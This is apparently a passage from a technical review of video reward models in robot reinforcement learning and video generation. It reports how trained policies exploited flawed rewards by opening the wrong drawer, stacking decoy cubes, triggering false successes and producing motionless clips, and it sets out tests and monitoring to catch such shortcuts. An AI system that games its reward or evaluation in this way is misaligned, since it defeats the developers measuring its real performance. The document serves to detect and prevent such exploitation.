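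A developer who tracked success would have noticed this failure, but not the one in the main experiment. Here the reward kept rising while performance fell, the usual sign that a policy has been optimized too hard against a flawed reward.

The restricted experiments included another reward model, LIV, which measures how well the final frame matches the instruction. In all four stacking runs with LIV, the selector learned to stack the blue decoy more often. In one run, wrong-object stacks rose from 18 of 64 rollouts to 53, and correct stacks fell from 15 to 2. But the same selectors showed no clear increase in wrong-object stacks with the near-red decoy. By contrast, Robometer's selectors increased wrong-object stacks only with the near-red decoy, and only in two of five runs. Across both tasks and both reward models, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 20 runs.

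### Trials on a physical robot

To test whether the wrong-drawer behaviour would persist outside the simulator, Luo and colleagues ran the trained policies on a Franka Research 3, a commercial robot arm, without further training. The cabinet, its drawers and the cameras matched the simulation in size and position. They ran 40 trials for each of six policies, three trained on Robometer and three on the ground-truth reward, and 120 trials for the initial policy.

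| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on ground truth | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The Robometer policies' rate of wrong-object failures was 14.2 percentage points higher than the ground-truth policies' rate, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0. The direction of the effect is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain. Each Robometer policy opened the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 of its 40 trials, compared with 3 to 5 for each ground-truth policy. The difference in success was too small to distinguish from chance.

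Robometer made the same mistake on real video. In the initial policy's trials, it scored wrong-object failures higher on average than successes (.59 versus .34), though from only 10 and 13 trials respectively. The trials show that the behaviour transfers to a real robot in a closely matched scene, but not how often it would occur with other furniture or tasks.

### False successes during learning on a real robot

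Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues had already seen a related problem when they compared Robometer with the smaller RoboReward model during training on a real robot. The robot had to take a bowl from a cluttered dish rack and put it on the table. It started with π₀, a general robot policy that succeeded in 20% of trials. Over 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, training kept π₀'s weights fixed and learned which noise to feed it.

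The reward model's output also determined when an episode counted as a success and ended. The threshold was a grade of 5 for RoboReward and a success probability above 0.6 for Robometer. The policy received a penalty of 1 for each step before success, which the reward model's score could partly offset. A false success therefore let the policy avoid all the remaining penalties, and it stopped the robot before it could do the task.

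| Reward model | True successes detected | False successes | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 | 55% |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 85% |

Only about one in eight of RoboReward's success signals was correct. It often gave the highest grade when the robot was handling an object other than the bowl. The policy's success rate still rose from 20% to 55%, so even a reward that is wrong this often can improve a policy. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues report that the false successes reinforced incorrect behaviour, but they did not count how often the trained policy handled the wrong object.

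In a longer task, the robot had to put corn into a pot standing in the dish rack and then put the lid on. The initial policy often dropped the corn near the pot. RoboReward frequently gave this a score of 5, so the robot moved on to the lid. After training with RoboReward, the policy often dropped the corn in various parts of the rack, and its success rate was still 20%. With Robometer, it reached 70%. Corn beside a pot looks much like the requested final arrangement, so this is a clear case of a policy repeating an error because the reward model accepted a near miss.

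The two rows of the table come from different sets of rollouts, because each reward model trained its own policy. A policy that exploits a reward model's mistakes also gives that model more chances to make them. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials.

Robometer's zero false successes contrast with its results in CRITICHACK's restricted drawer experiments, where its threshold of .6 would have accepted 89% of wrong-object failures and only 73% of real successes. One likely reason is that the bowl differed in kind from the objects around it, while the drawers differed from each other mainly in position. Another is that the drawer rollouts came from selectors that were being trained against Robometer and so favoured rollouts it scored too highly.

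### Earlier success classifiers

Robotics researchers knew that policies could fool learned rewards before they used large video models for the purpose. A common earlier method was to train a classifier to recognise successful states and reward the robot according to its output. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, describes this reward as

r(s) = log p(e | s),

where s is the robot's current observation and p(e | s) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the task is complete. Raising that estimate from .01 to .9 raises the reward from −4.6 to −0.1, whether or not anything useful has happened. Reinforcement learning can therefore lead the robot to "adversarial" states that the classifier wrongly accepts.

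According to *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), how much policies exploit the classifier depends strongly on the failed examples in its training data. A fixed classifier would need failed examples from across the whole range of possible states. In that paper's method, a person instead labels a modest number of states during training. VICE, an earlier method that *SERL* also offers, adds every state the policy visits to the classifier's data as a failure and retrains the classifier after each round. The policy and the classifier then compete, as in a generative adversarial network, where one network makes fakes and the other is trained to detect them.

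The initial policy already opened the upper drawer in one out of seven rollouts, moving competently and producing a result that people would recognise at once. The wrong-drawer policies therefore did not need to search for unusual states. Because the reward models were frozen, nothing in training corrected their high scores for this behaviour as it became more common.

### Generated videos of robots

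A robot world model predicts how a scene will change as the robot acts, often by generating a video. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained such models with two general video rewards, VideoAlign (another name for VideoReward) and UnifiedReward-Flex. They describe four kinds of exploitation in the generated clips and give one example of each:

- Occlusion: blur, shadows or objects in the way hide physical defects. A clip of two arms separating a pair of cans scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality.
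- Loss of motion: the scene stays still or changes only trivially. A clip of a robot holding a sofa cushion scored 2.76 out of 5 for alignment with the prompt.
- Simplified background: the generator leaves out details that it might draw badly. A clip set in a workshop scored 0.80 for visual quality.
- Impossible physics: the clip superficially matches the prompt but breaks physical laws. A clip of two arms opening a tissue box scored 3 out of 5 for physics.

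These cases are weaker evidence than the robot experiments. Li, Lin and colleagues do not report how often each pattern occurred or whether it became more common during training. The rewards mostly fluctuated within a narrow range, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the generators had learned to exploit them.

Some of the scores are also less damning than they appear. The clip with the cans scored only 0.35 for alignment with its prompt, so one part of VideoAlign did detect a problem. The tissue-box clip received the lowest possible alignment score. The cushion prompt was for one arm to make slight adjustments while the other stayed still, so even a good clip would contain little movement. Still, the examples show that adding such scores together is risky, because a sharp picture can offset the robot's failure to do the task.

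### Object identity and frame order

None of these experiments shows that a policy exploited a reward model's insensitivity to frame order. The best-documented failures involve the wrong object, an error visible in the final frame alone.

Luo and colleagues' tests with altered instructions suggest that the reward models have trouble linking the words to the right object. When the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer and RoboReward-8B both still favoured rollouts that opened the middle one, though RoboReward-8B's margin was small (average grades of 4.91 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the upper). The instruction did affect scores in other ways. When it was "pick up the cup", Robometer's average score on the drawer rollouts fell below .02 for every kind of outcome.

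A control reward in the same study also suggests that a lack of frame-order information was not the problem. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 rollouts labelled by the simulator as successes or failures. Its inputs were the average of image features from near the end of the rollout and the difference between that average and the features at the start, so it had no information about what happened in between. Across six runs from the second initial policy, training on the classifier's output raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Comparing the start and end was therefore enough, provided the classifier had learned which drawer mattered.

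Access to frame order did not predict wrong-object failures either. LIV receives only the final frame, yet it did not clearly increase these failures in any of its six drawer runs. Robometer receives eight frames in order and increased wrong-object failures in all five of its drawer runs. LIV also did not clearly increase success in any of its six runs, so it was not a better reward for the task.

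A reward model that ignores frame order could still mislead a policy when the task depends on direction or sequence. To isolate that effect, researchers would need a task in which successful and failed rollouts contain nearly the same frames in different orders, such as turning a knob a full circle clockwise rather than anticlockwise. They could then train the same policy with each of two reward models that differ only in whether they use frame order.

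## Tests that detect the shortcut before and during training

Training a policy just to check its reward is expensive. A developer can learn much of the same beforehand by changing one thing in a recorded video or its instruction and comparing the reward model's scores for the original and changed versions.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | Result that suggests a shortcut | What the test can miss |
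|---|---|---|---|---|
| No frames | Black frames replace the video | Instruction and length | The score barely changes | Any shortcut that uses the picture |
| One frame | Copies of one frame replace the video | Instruction and length | Successes still outscore failures | Whether the other frames matter for their order or only for what they show |
| Shuffling | Order of the frames | The frames themselves | The score stays the same on a task that depends on order | Reactions to sudden jumps |
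| Reversal | Direction of time | The frames and their neighbours | A reversed success keeps its score | Reliance on the last frame |
| Freezing | Movement | Objects, scene and length | The still clip scores as well as the original | Confusion about direction or order |
| Swapped instruction | The words | The video | The score stays high | Mistakes about how the robot reached the result |
| Matched pair | The path | Instruction, objects and end state | Both rollouts get the same score | Any difference that the pair does not contain |

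### Baselines with no frames or one frame

A no-frame baseline measures how much of a model's performance comes from the text. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) keeps a prompt about a cooking procedure fixed and pairs it with black frames, an unrelated video or a video whose steps are in a different order. The prompt's wording implies that cutting comes before cooking, as it does in ordinary cooking videos, so a correct answer on an ordinary video does not show whether the model used the video.

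The equivalent test for a reward model is to score black frames under every instruction in the test set. If they score 0.4 for "close the drawer" and 0.1 for "fold the towel", the difference comes from the wording alone.

This baseline is worth repeating after any further training. In Sadhu and Cooper's experiments, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on CLEVRER by 19.0 points with ordered frames and by 20.0 points with no frames. An older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, went from 15.0% to around 40% on MVBench without any video. The two gains without frames cannot come from better use of the frames.

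*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) compares a model's scores on blank frames, one frame repeated throughout, and the full video. The gain from one frame to the full video shows whether a question needs several frames. A separate comparison with shuffled frames shows whether it needs their order. The table gives both gains, in percentage points, for Qwen3-VL on TempCompass, a benchmark of 410 short videos.

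| Subject of the question | Full video over one frame | Ordered over shuffled frames |
|---|---|---|
| Change in an attribute, such as colour | 52 | 37 |
| Order of events | 21 | 30 |
| Direction of movement | 19 | 12 |
| Speed | 11 | 1 |
| Action | 5 | 1 |

Questions about speed need several frames, but Qwen3-VL did almost as well on them when the frames were shuffled, so the 11 points in the first column don't show that it uses temporal order.

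For the order of events, the second gain is larger than the first because the single frame was the opening frame, which often shows what happened first. Using a middle frame avoids this leak. The choice of frame matters even more for robot rollouts, where the first frame rarely shows success and the last often does. A developer should therefore test the first frame alone, the last frame alone, and the two together.

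If the last frame separates successes from failures as well as the whole video does, the test rollouts may contain no failures that require earlier frames to detect. Better performance with more frames is also ambiguous. In *GenState-AI* (2026), which uses generated videos with clear final states, retrieval models did better on average with five frames than with only the last. The paper notes that this does not prove the models reason about sequence, since extra frames also show more of the scene.

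A related control keeps the frames in order but removes their colour and texture. *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* (2026) does this by blurring the frames and converting them to greyscale, which preserves the rough layout. A reward model that identifies success by the colour of the drawer front should do much worse on these clips.

### Why shuffling alone misleads

Shuffling is the most common test for the use of frame order. Sadhu and Cooper calculate order sensitivity as

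Δ = (1/n) · Σ (cᵢ,ordered − cᵢ,shuffled),

where c is 1 if the model answers question i correctly and 0 otherwise. They estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole videos instead of single questions, because the answers to several questions about one video tend to be right or wrong together. With a reward model, c can record whether a success outscored a failure.

A model can have a large Δ even if it cannot tell closing from opening, because it may react to the sudden jumps that shuffling creates.

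Shuffling larger pieces of a clip produces fewer jumps than shuffling individual frames. A developer could cut the drawer clip into the approach, the push and the retreat, and rearrange only those pieces. One test in *Interpretable Modeling of Articulatory Temporal Dynamics from real-time MRI for Phoneme Recognition* (2025), a study of speech in MRI video, moves whole speech sounds, and another shuffles the frames within each sound.

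Reversing a video creates no jumps because every frame keeps its neighbours. *No Place to Hide* (2026), a test of false answers about videos, mainly uses full reversal for its questions about time, on the grounds that it disturbs the meaning of the sequence least.

A small Δ is not always a fault either. *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026) reports that GPT-5 correctly answered 75.5% of 200 questions about spaces and the objects in them when the frames were in order, and 75.0% when they were fully shuffled. The paper concludes that such models build a static picture of a space rather than one that depends on time. But even a person may not need ordered frames to work out how a room is laid out.

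*Moment-Video* (2026) separates these cases by also removing the frames that show the decisive event. If removal lowers accuracy but shuffling does not, the model is using the evidence and does not need its order. If neither lowers accuracy, the model is probably answering without the relevant part of the video. On questions that depend only on whether a brief event is visible, shuffling left Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy almost unchanged (28.9% to 29.6%), while removing the event lowered it. On questions that involve counting repeated events, shuffling cut accuracy from 21.4% to 11.0%.

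Freezing a clip, by replacing its frames with copies of the first, exposes a weakness that shuffling or reversing them does not. *Generative Action Tell-Tales* (2025), which evaluates human movement in generated video, applies all three. Its smoothness measure gets worse when frames are shuffled or reversed but fails to detect freezing, as the consistency rewards did on the motion ladder.

Two frozen clips made from a successful rollout are useful for testing a robot's reward model. If the task is to close a drawer, a clip that repeats the last frame shows a drawer that was shut all along, so a model that gives it full marks is scoring only the final image. A clip that repeats the first frame shows an open drawer and a motionless arm, so a progress score that rises during it is tracking elapsed time. Frozen clips are unfamiliar input, though, so a low score does not prove that the model detected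 the missing movement.

### Reversed frames with their original position codes

A model that passes these tests may still not be getting the frame order from the images. Transformers also receive position codes, which normally match the order of the images. Rahman broke this match by reversing the frames while keeping each frame's original position code. In a clip of a background turning from pink to blue, the images then run from blue to pink, but the codes still mark the pink frames as first.

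Rahman scored each answer against two keys, one for the original event and one for the reversed event, because a fall in accuracy alone would not distinguish a model that follows the reversed pictures from one that is disrupted by the conflict. As a control, Rahman also tested the same models on the reversed clips with matching codes. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 on two kinds of question from TVBench.

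| Question and model | Matching codes: reversed event | Conflicting codes: reversed event | Conflicting codes: original event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of movement, Qwen3-VL | 79% | 65% | 5% |
| Direction of movement, Molmo2 | 60% | 8% | 67% |
| Change of scene, Qwen3-VL | 77% | 69% | 32% |
| Change of scene, Molmo2 | 78% | 15% | 85% |

Guessing would give 25% for direction and 50% for change of scene. With matching codes, both models usually described the reversed event correctly. With conflicting codes, Qwen3-VL mostly still described what the frames showed, while Molmo2 switched to describing the original event, which it had not seen. The frames were the same in both conditions, so the codes alone caused the switch.

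Ordinary tests would not have revealed this. On TempCompass, both model families scored about 20 points higher with the full video than with one frame, and both lost accuracy when the frames were shuffled. Before any alteration, the two 8B models both scored 97.2% on a set of questions about changing attributes.

Rahman presents the conflict between position codes and pictures as a diagnosis, not an estimate of how often models fail in practice, where the two agree. The test also requires access to a model's internals, and all the models tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The result matters for progress rewards because a model trained to output t/T could compute it from the position codes alone. Robometer starts from the 4B version of Qwen3-VL, which also followed the pictures, but fine-tuning on such targets could change that. Running the same test on Robometer would check this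 directly.

A low score on a reversed video may also reflect strange physics instead of the task. TempCompass includes 95 clips that are already reversed, and Rahman showed them to seven models in the normal way. For six of the models, 59% to 75% of the wrong answers described the event running forwards, compared with about 37% if the mistakes were random. One clip showed construction in reverse, which looks like demolition, and models answered that the building was going up. Reversed robot videos can contain similar oddities, such as a dropped cup that rises into the gripper, so drawers and sliding blocks are better test objects than anything that falls.

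### Swapped instructions and matched pairs

Swapping the instruction tests whether a score depends on the task at all. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) scores every video under every instruction and arranges the results in a grid. A good model gives each video its highest score under the instruction the robot was following.

The grid is rescaled so that every row and column adds up to one, which makes the matches easy to see but hides the level of the scores. A grid with .90 for every match and .60 for every mismatch looks the same after rescaling as one with .30 and .20, although the model that produced the first grid gives far too much credit for the wrong task. A developer who plans to use the scores as rewards also needs the original numbers.

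The wrong instructions must also be similar to the right one. Robometer's scores collapsed when an instruction about a drawer was changed to one about a cup, but Robometer still confused the middle drawer with the upper one. Luo and colleagues also tried to correct the scores with the swapped instruction, subtracting the score under "open the upper drawer" from the score under "open the middle drawer", but the difference still ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

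Another version of the test narrows the instruction instead of replacing it. Liang and colleagues took rollouts in which the robot had finished only part of a task, and compared each model's score for that part with its score for the whole task. General-purpose models that saw the full video usually scored the finished part higher. The Robo-Dopamine models, VLAC-Cut and SOLE-R1 did so in fewer than half of the comparisons.

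Matched pairs keep the instruction fixed and vary what the robot does. In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had people stage such contrasts in 35 tasks by controlling robots remotely. After the same kind of error, the robot carries on, corrects it, or tries to correct it and fails. In other rollouts, the robot repeats an action, so almost the same view recurs after different amounts of work. A model can score those moments correctly only if it uses what came before.

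Liu and colleagues found that some models that did well on forward progress and memory still responded poorly when the robot lost progress. In one example, the value rises while the video plays backwards. People staged the failures, so these may differ from the failures a trained policy would produce.

*Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding* (2026) takes two videos that differ in their timing or order of events and checks whether each outscores the other when both are scored against its description. A model that always prefers the sharper video gets one comparison right and the other wrong.

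This is a demanding test when a model scores each video separately, because differences between the videos can outweigh the gap between right and wrong descriptions, as Choi, Kang and colleagues found. Suppose the two videos have average scores m₁ and m₂, and that the right description beats the wrong one by g for both. Both comparisons come out right only if

|m₁ − m₂| < g.

If the averages are further apart than that, the video with the higher average wins both comparisons.

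### Value-order correlation, forwards and backwards

For progress models, the usual summary is value-order correlation (VOC):

VOC = rank correlation of (v₁, …, v_T) with (1, …, T),

where vₜ is the score at frame t. It is 1 if the scores always rise, −1 if they always fall, and near 0 if they have no relation to time. Four frames with scores .1, .4, .3 and .9 have a VOC of .8, because the middle two are out of order.

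Ma and colleagues introduced VOC for expert demonstrations, in which later frames should be closer to the goal. They also expected a good model to produce a low VOC on poor rollouts, and used this to judge the quality of robot data. But a clock, which outputs only the fraction of time elapsed, t/T, gets a perfect VOC on any demonstration.

Trained models can come close to this. In the benchmark by Liang and colleagues, RoboReward had a higher VOC than VLAC-Cut (.81 versus .70), but VLAC-Cut was much better at detecting lost progress. VOC also depends heavily on the videos. TOPReward, running on Qwen3-VL-8B, scored .94 on successful episodes from its developers' own benchmark and .38 on the successful rollouts that Liang and colleagues used, although the two evaluations also used different correlation formulas.

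Playing a video backwards shows whether a reward model follows the task or only tracks elapsed time. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced VLAC, reverses the whole sequence and checks whether the scores reverse with it. A model that follows the task gets a second correlation near 1, while one that only tracks time gets −1. The paper combines the two correlations in a harmonic mean.

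*RoboBrain 2.5* (2026), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, reports both correlations on six datasets. Each cell below gives the forward correlation and then the reversed one, multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-8B | RoboBrain 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 98.4 / 76.3 | 97.0 / 19.2 | 72.3 / 22.1 | 99.0 / 98.9 |
| DROID | 90.6 / 44.2 | 91.5 / 15.3 | 81.3 / 10.4 | 90.8 / 90.1 |
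| Galaxea | 88.9 / 35.3 | 88.8 / 10.0 | 80.0 / 5.5 | 93.4 / 95.8 |
| AgiBot | 81.4 / 58.7 | 90.0 / 15.9 | 82.5 / 5.3 | 83.1 / 88.6 |
| EgoDex | 80.5 / 50.2 | 78.1 / 22.8 | 63.9 / 12.8 | 79.1 / 85.0 |
| RoboCasa | 67.9 / 34.3 | 77.9 / 10.7 | 59.1 / 0.0 | 98.5 / 98.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 98.4 on forward videos, but its best result on reversed videos was 76.3. GPT-5.2 did about as well on forward videos and far worse on reversed ones. Its reversed scores were still well above −100, so it did not simply predict more progress as time passed. It may have judged progress from the images in some videos and assumed it in others.

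RoboBrain 2.5 was trained on pairs of states that include backward steps, and some of its training data came from the same sources as the tests. Its balanced results are therefore less surprising than the general models' imbalance.

A model can get a high reversed VOC without using dynamic cues. If it scores each frame separately by how close to shut the drawer looks, it gets a perfect result in both directions. In the RoboBrain test, the models also received pictures of the start and the goal, so they could compare each frame with both. Reversed VOC tests for reliance on elapsed time, so matched pairs are still needed to test for reliance on appearance.

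### A check on the initial policy

Altered videos show what a reward model can get wrong, but not which mistakes a particular policy will learn. For that, Luo and colleagues use the policy's own behaviour before training:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation set.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
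4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with the average score of the rollouts they could replace. If it is higher, expect them to become more common.

The last step applies the exponential tilt. The comparison is with all rollouts for the drawer task and with correct stacks for the stacking task, where the policy mainly chose a position.

The check took 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can label the rollouts automatically. On a real robot, a person can label them by watching the videos, which is practical for a few hundred rollouts but much less so for every round of training.

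The prediction was right in all nine studies. The last column gives the percentage-point change in wrong-object failures minus the change under a ground-truth reward. "Modified" marks a version of Robometer's reward that Luo and colleagues designed to remove the error.

| Task and reward | Prediction | Wrong-object failures, before and after | Difference from ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | Rise | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
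| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | Rise | 14% → 26% | +9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer's published recipe | Rise | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, Robometer, second initial policy | Rise | 17% → 20% | +5.3 |
| Drawer, modified Robometer | No rise | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | Rise | 20% → 69% | +68.8 |
| Stacking, target second, near-red decoy | No rise | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first, both decoys | No rise | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
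| Stacking, target first, modified Robometer | No rise | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training. The exceptions are the two drawer studies with Robometer's ordinary success probability.

Nine out of nine is a good record, but the studies are not independent, since four of the five predicted rises come from one drawer task. The stacking results are more convincing because the same reward model produced opposite predictions when the cubes swapped places, and training confirmed both.

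To choose the right comparison, a developer has to know something about how the policy makes its choices. With the target in the second position, stacks of the wrong cube averaged about .52, below the .73 for correct stacks but above the .34 for all rollouts. Comparing them with all rollouts would have produced a false alarm.

The check predicts the direction of the change better than its size. On the drawer task, wrong-object failures scored above the overall average by .29 with Robometer's success probability, .16 with RoboReward-8B and .07 with Robometer's recipe, but became more common by about the same amount in all three cases. The rewards use different scales, so their gaps are not comparable. Within the restricted drawer runs that used Robometer, the gap correlated at .80 with the change in wrong-object failures, while the reward model's ability to separate successes from those failures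 (AUROC) correlated at only .10.

The check also covers only the failures that someone thought to label. But the formula is not specific to wrong objects, so a developer can make the same comparison for near misses, spills or any other outcome that occurs often enough in the initial rollouts.

### Monitoring during training

A check based on initial behaviour can miss what a policy learns later. The first requirement during training is an outcome measure that does not come from the reward model or a closely related model. This can be the drawer's position in simulation, or a drawer sensor or a person's judgment of a sample of videos on a real robot.

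Evaluations should count specific failures as well as successes, because the success rate rose along with the unwanted behaviour in the drawer experiments. These counts should include rollouts that also succeeded. Training on Robometer increased the share of rollouts in which the robot opened the upper drawer by 15.7 points, compared with 5.0 under the ground-truth reward. Counting only failed rollouts put the Robometer increase at 10.9 points.

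Small evaluations can easily miss such changes. Suppose that wrong-object failures rise from 14% to 25% and that a developer runs 100 rollouts before training and 100 after. The standard error of the difference is

√(.14 × .86/100 + .25 × .75/100) ≈ .055,

so the increase is only about two standard errors. With 512 rollouts each time, as in the main drawer experiments, it is about 4.5. Using the same starting positions every time also helps, because it shows which earlier failures turned into successes and which turned into something else.

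A developer should record these counts at several checkpoints, along with the KL divergence from the initial policy. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-object failures increased with KL at every checkpoint they measured. A stronger KL penalty would therefore slow this increase but not reverse it.

For a video generator, the corresponding record is a motion statistic that isn't part of the reward. It should cover prompts that ask for movement separately, since an average over all prompts can hide a loss of motion in those clips. Another learned score may miss the loss, as VideoReward's motion-quality head scored nearly still clips highest. Flicker or camera shake can also raise measured motion, so someone has to watch a sample of the clips.

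The highest-scoring rollouts deserve particular attention, since they included most of the evidence of Robometer's error in the second drawer study. A short review is often enough to find such a problem. If a fifth of the highest-scoring rollouts share a fault, the chance that 20 of them picked at random all lack it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Estimating how common the fault is overall still requires a random sample of all rollouts.

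### Matching the tests to the exploits

| Exploit | Test before training | Measurement during training |
|---|---|---|
| Staged or premature end state | Pairs of near misses and completed attempts | Final position from a sensor or simulator |
| Harmful path | Pairs with the same last frame, one with damage on the way | Collisions, spills and excessive force |
| Goal reached, then lost | Rollouts that succeed and then undo the result | State at the end and a few seconds later |
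| Wrong object | An instruction that names a neighbouring object, and the check on the initial policy | Every movement of an unnamed object, including in successes |
| Motion without effect | The same movement with and without contact | Change in the object itself |
| Camera illusion | Scores for the same rollout from another camera | Top-scoring rollouts from a view that the reward model does not receive |
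| Freezing or hovering | Clips that stop just short of the goal, at several lengths | Time without progress and length of episodes |
| Motion collapse | Copies of a clip with held or frozen frames | Motion statistics on prompts that ask for movement |

### A test plan for "close the drawer"

Suppose a kitchen unit has one drawer beside a cupboard door, and both usually start open. The developer first defines success without reference to the reward model. The drawer must start at least 10 cm open and stay within 5 mm of shut for the last second, the cupboard door must not move, and nothing may fall.

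Next, the developer records about 20 examples of each clip below, except the reversed ones, which need no new recordings. The table shows the score each clip should get and the scores that three simple shortcuts would give it.

| Clip | Correct score | Last frame only | Frames without order | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drawer closes | High | High | High | High |
| The same clip in reverse | Low | Low | High | High |
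| The drawer is shut from the start | Low | High | Low | High |
| The drawer closes and springs open | Low | Low | High | High |
| The drawer closes, but a glass falls out of view | Low | High | Low | High |
| The drawer stays open and the arm does not move | Low | Low | Low | High |

No single row identifies the shortcut, but each column has a different pattern. Real models will fall between these patterns, so the developer should compare average scores and look at the spread within each row.

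In a separate test for the cupboard, the developer records the robot closing the cupboard door, then scores those clips and the drawer clips under both "close the drawer" and "close the cupboard". The clips that match each instruction should score higher under it. The developer also scores black frames under both instructions to check whether the wording alone favours one of them.

The developer then runs the initial policy 300 times. The numbers here are invented:

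| Outcome | Rollouts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 60 | .72 |
| Drawer left 1 to 3 cm open | 45 | .66 |
| Cupboard closed instead | 30 | .55 |
| Other failure | 165 | .15 |

The average over all rollouts is .38. If training can replace any rollout with any other, both near misses and cupboard closures should become more common, even though successes score highest, so the reward needs to change before training begins.

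Once a revised reward passes, training can start, with 200 evaluation rollouts after every tenth round. The cupboard closure rate began at 10%. With these sample sizes, chance alone would rarely raise it above about 16%, so a higher rate is a reason to pause. At each evaluation, the developer also watches 20 of the highest-scoring rollouts from a side camera that the reward model does not use. If the drawer looks shut from the front but the side view shows a gap, training should stop, even if the reward is still rising.

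## Training and redesigning reward models to use change over time

Repairs to video reward models change the training examples, the input, or the scoring procedure. A repaired model may do well on recorded videos and still fail when a policy optimizes against it. The table therefore marks which repairs researchers have also tested by training a policy.

| Repair | What it changes | Test by training a policy |
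|---|---|---|
| Pairs of clips that differ in one property | Training examples | Yes, a video generator |
| Relabelled and clipped robot videos | Training examples | Yes, on a real robot |
| Rewound robot videos | Training examples | Yes, in simulation and from real-robot recordings |
| Failure videos in the prompt | Examples shown to the model | No |
| Differences between frames | Input | Yes, two video generators |
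| A separate code for task-related change | Input | Yes, in simulation and from real-robot recordings |
| Pairs of frames | Input | Yes, in simulation |
| Re-rendered frames | Scoring procedure | Yes, in simulation, with trials on a real robot |
| Updates to the reward model during training | Scoring procedure | Yes, a video generator |

### Changing the training examples

When a developer makes a pair by damaging one property of a clip, nobody has to label it, because the original is better by construction. Li, He and colleagues used the eight alterations from their benchmark to build 160,000 training pairs. They trained two reward models on them. IsoVRM-Q2 started from a general vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, and IsoVRM-VR started from VideoReward, which had already learned from people's choices. Apart from an allowance for ties, the loss for each pair is

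−log σ(s(original) − s(altered)),

where s is the model's score and σ converts the difference into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, which falls as the original's lead grows.

On shuffled clips made from new prompts, IsoVRM-Q2 reached 84.9% accuracy and IsoVRM-VR 89.5%, compared with 60.8% for VideoReward. But the test used the same kinds of alteration as the training, and the models may have learned to penalize the jumps between segments instead of the wrong order. Reversed clips would separate these explanations because they have the wrong order without the jumps, but the eight alterations do not include reversal. The training brought little or no gain on two benchmarks where a model picks the right caption for a video. IsoVRM-VR scored 69.7% on TempCompass and 18.4% on TemporalBench, compared with 69.5% and 21.3% for VideoReward.

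Li, He and colleagues then trained the same video generator on each reward. The second column of the table shows the share of comparisons in which people preferred each trained generator to one of the others. The other columns show VBench-2.0 scores.

| Reward used in training | Preferred by people | Average, 18 dimensions | Movements in the requested order | Camera movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
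| None | | 47.3 | 19.9 | 15.7 |
| VideoReward | 43.3% | 49.0 | 17.1 | 7.4 |
| IsoVRM-Q2 | 55.4% | 49.8 | 17.7 | 16.7 |
| IsoVRM-VR | 51.2% | 51.5 | 13.8 | 10.2 |

People preferred the generators trained on the new rewards, although repeated judgements of the same pair agreed only 59% of the time. The higher averages depend heavily on one dimension, consistency between views, which was 33.4 with VideoReward and about 70 with each of the new rewards.

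Neither new reward made the generator better at showing movements in the requested order. The order was correct in 36 of 181 clips before training, 32 after training on IsoVRM-Q2 and 25 after training on IsoVRM-VR, and differences of this size could be chance. The lack of improvement may be because generators rarely produce clips with shuffled segments, so a reward that penalizes shuffling does little to separate the eight clips compared for each prompt.

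Public robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues turned successes into failures in two ways when they built RoboReward. Counterfactual relabelling keeps the video and changes the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the new instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure if it is to clean the pot. Language models generate the new instructions, and a vision-language model rejects examples whose grade does not fit the video. Clipping keeps the instruction and cuts the video off before the robot has finished.

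To measure what each method added, they trained the 4-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data. The table gives the average error of its grades, which run from 1 to 5. RoboArena is the part of the benchmark in which real policies produced the failures.

| Training data | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
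| No clipped or relabelled videos | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| No reward training (original Qwen3-VL-4B) | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Training without the artificial failures made the model worse on the full benchmark, presumably because every added demonstration had the top grade. Including the artificial failures made almost no difference on RoboArena. It produced a large gain on the rest of the benchmark, but part of that gain arose because the test set includes relabelled and clipped videos like those in the training data.

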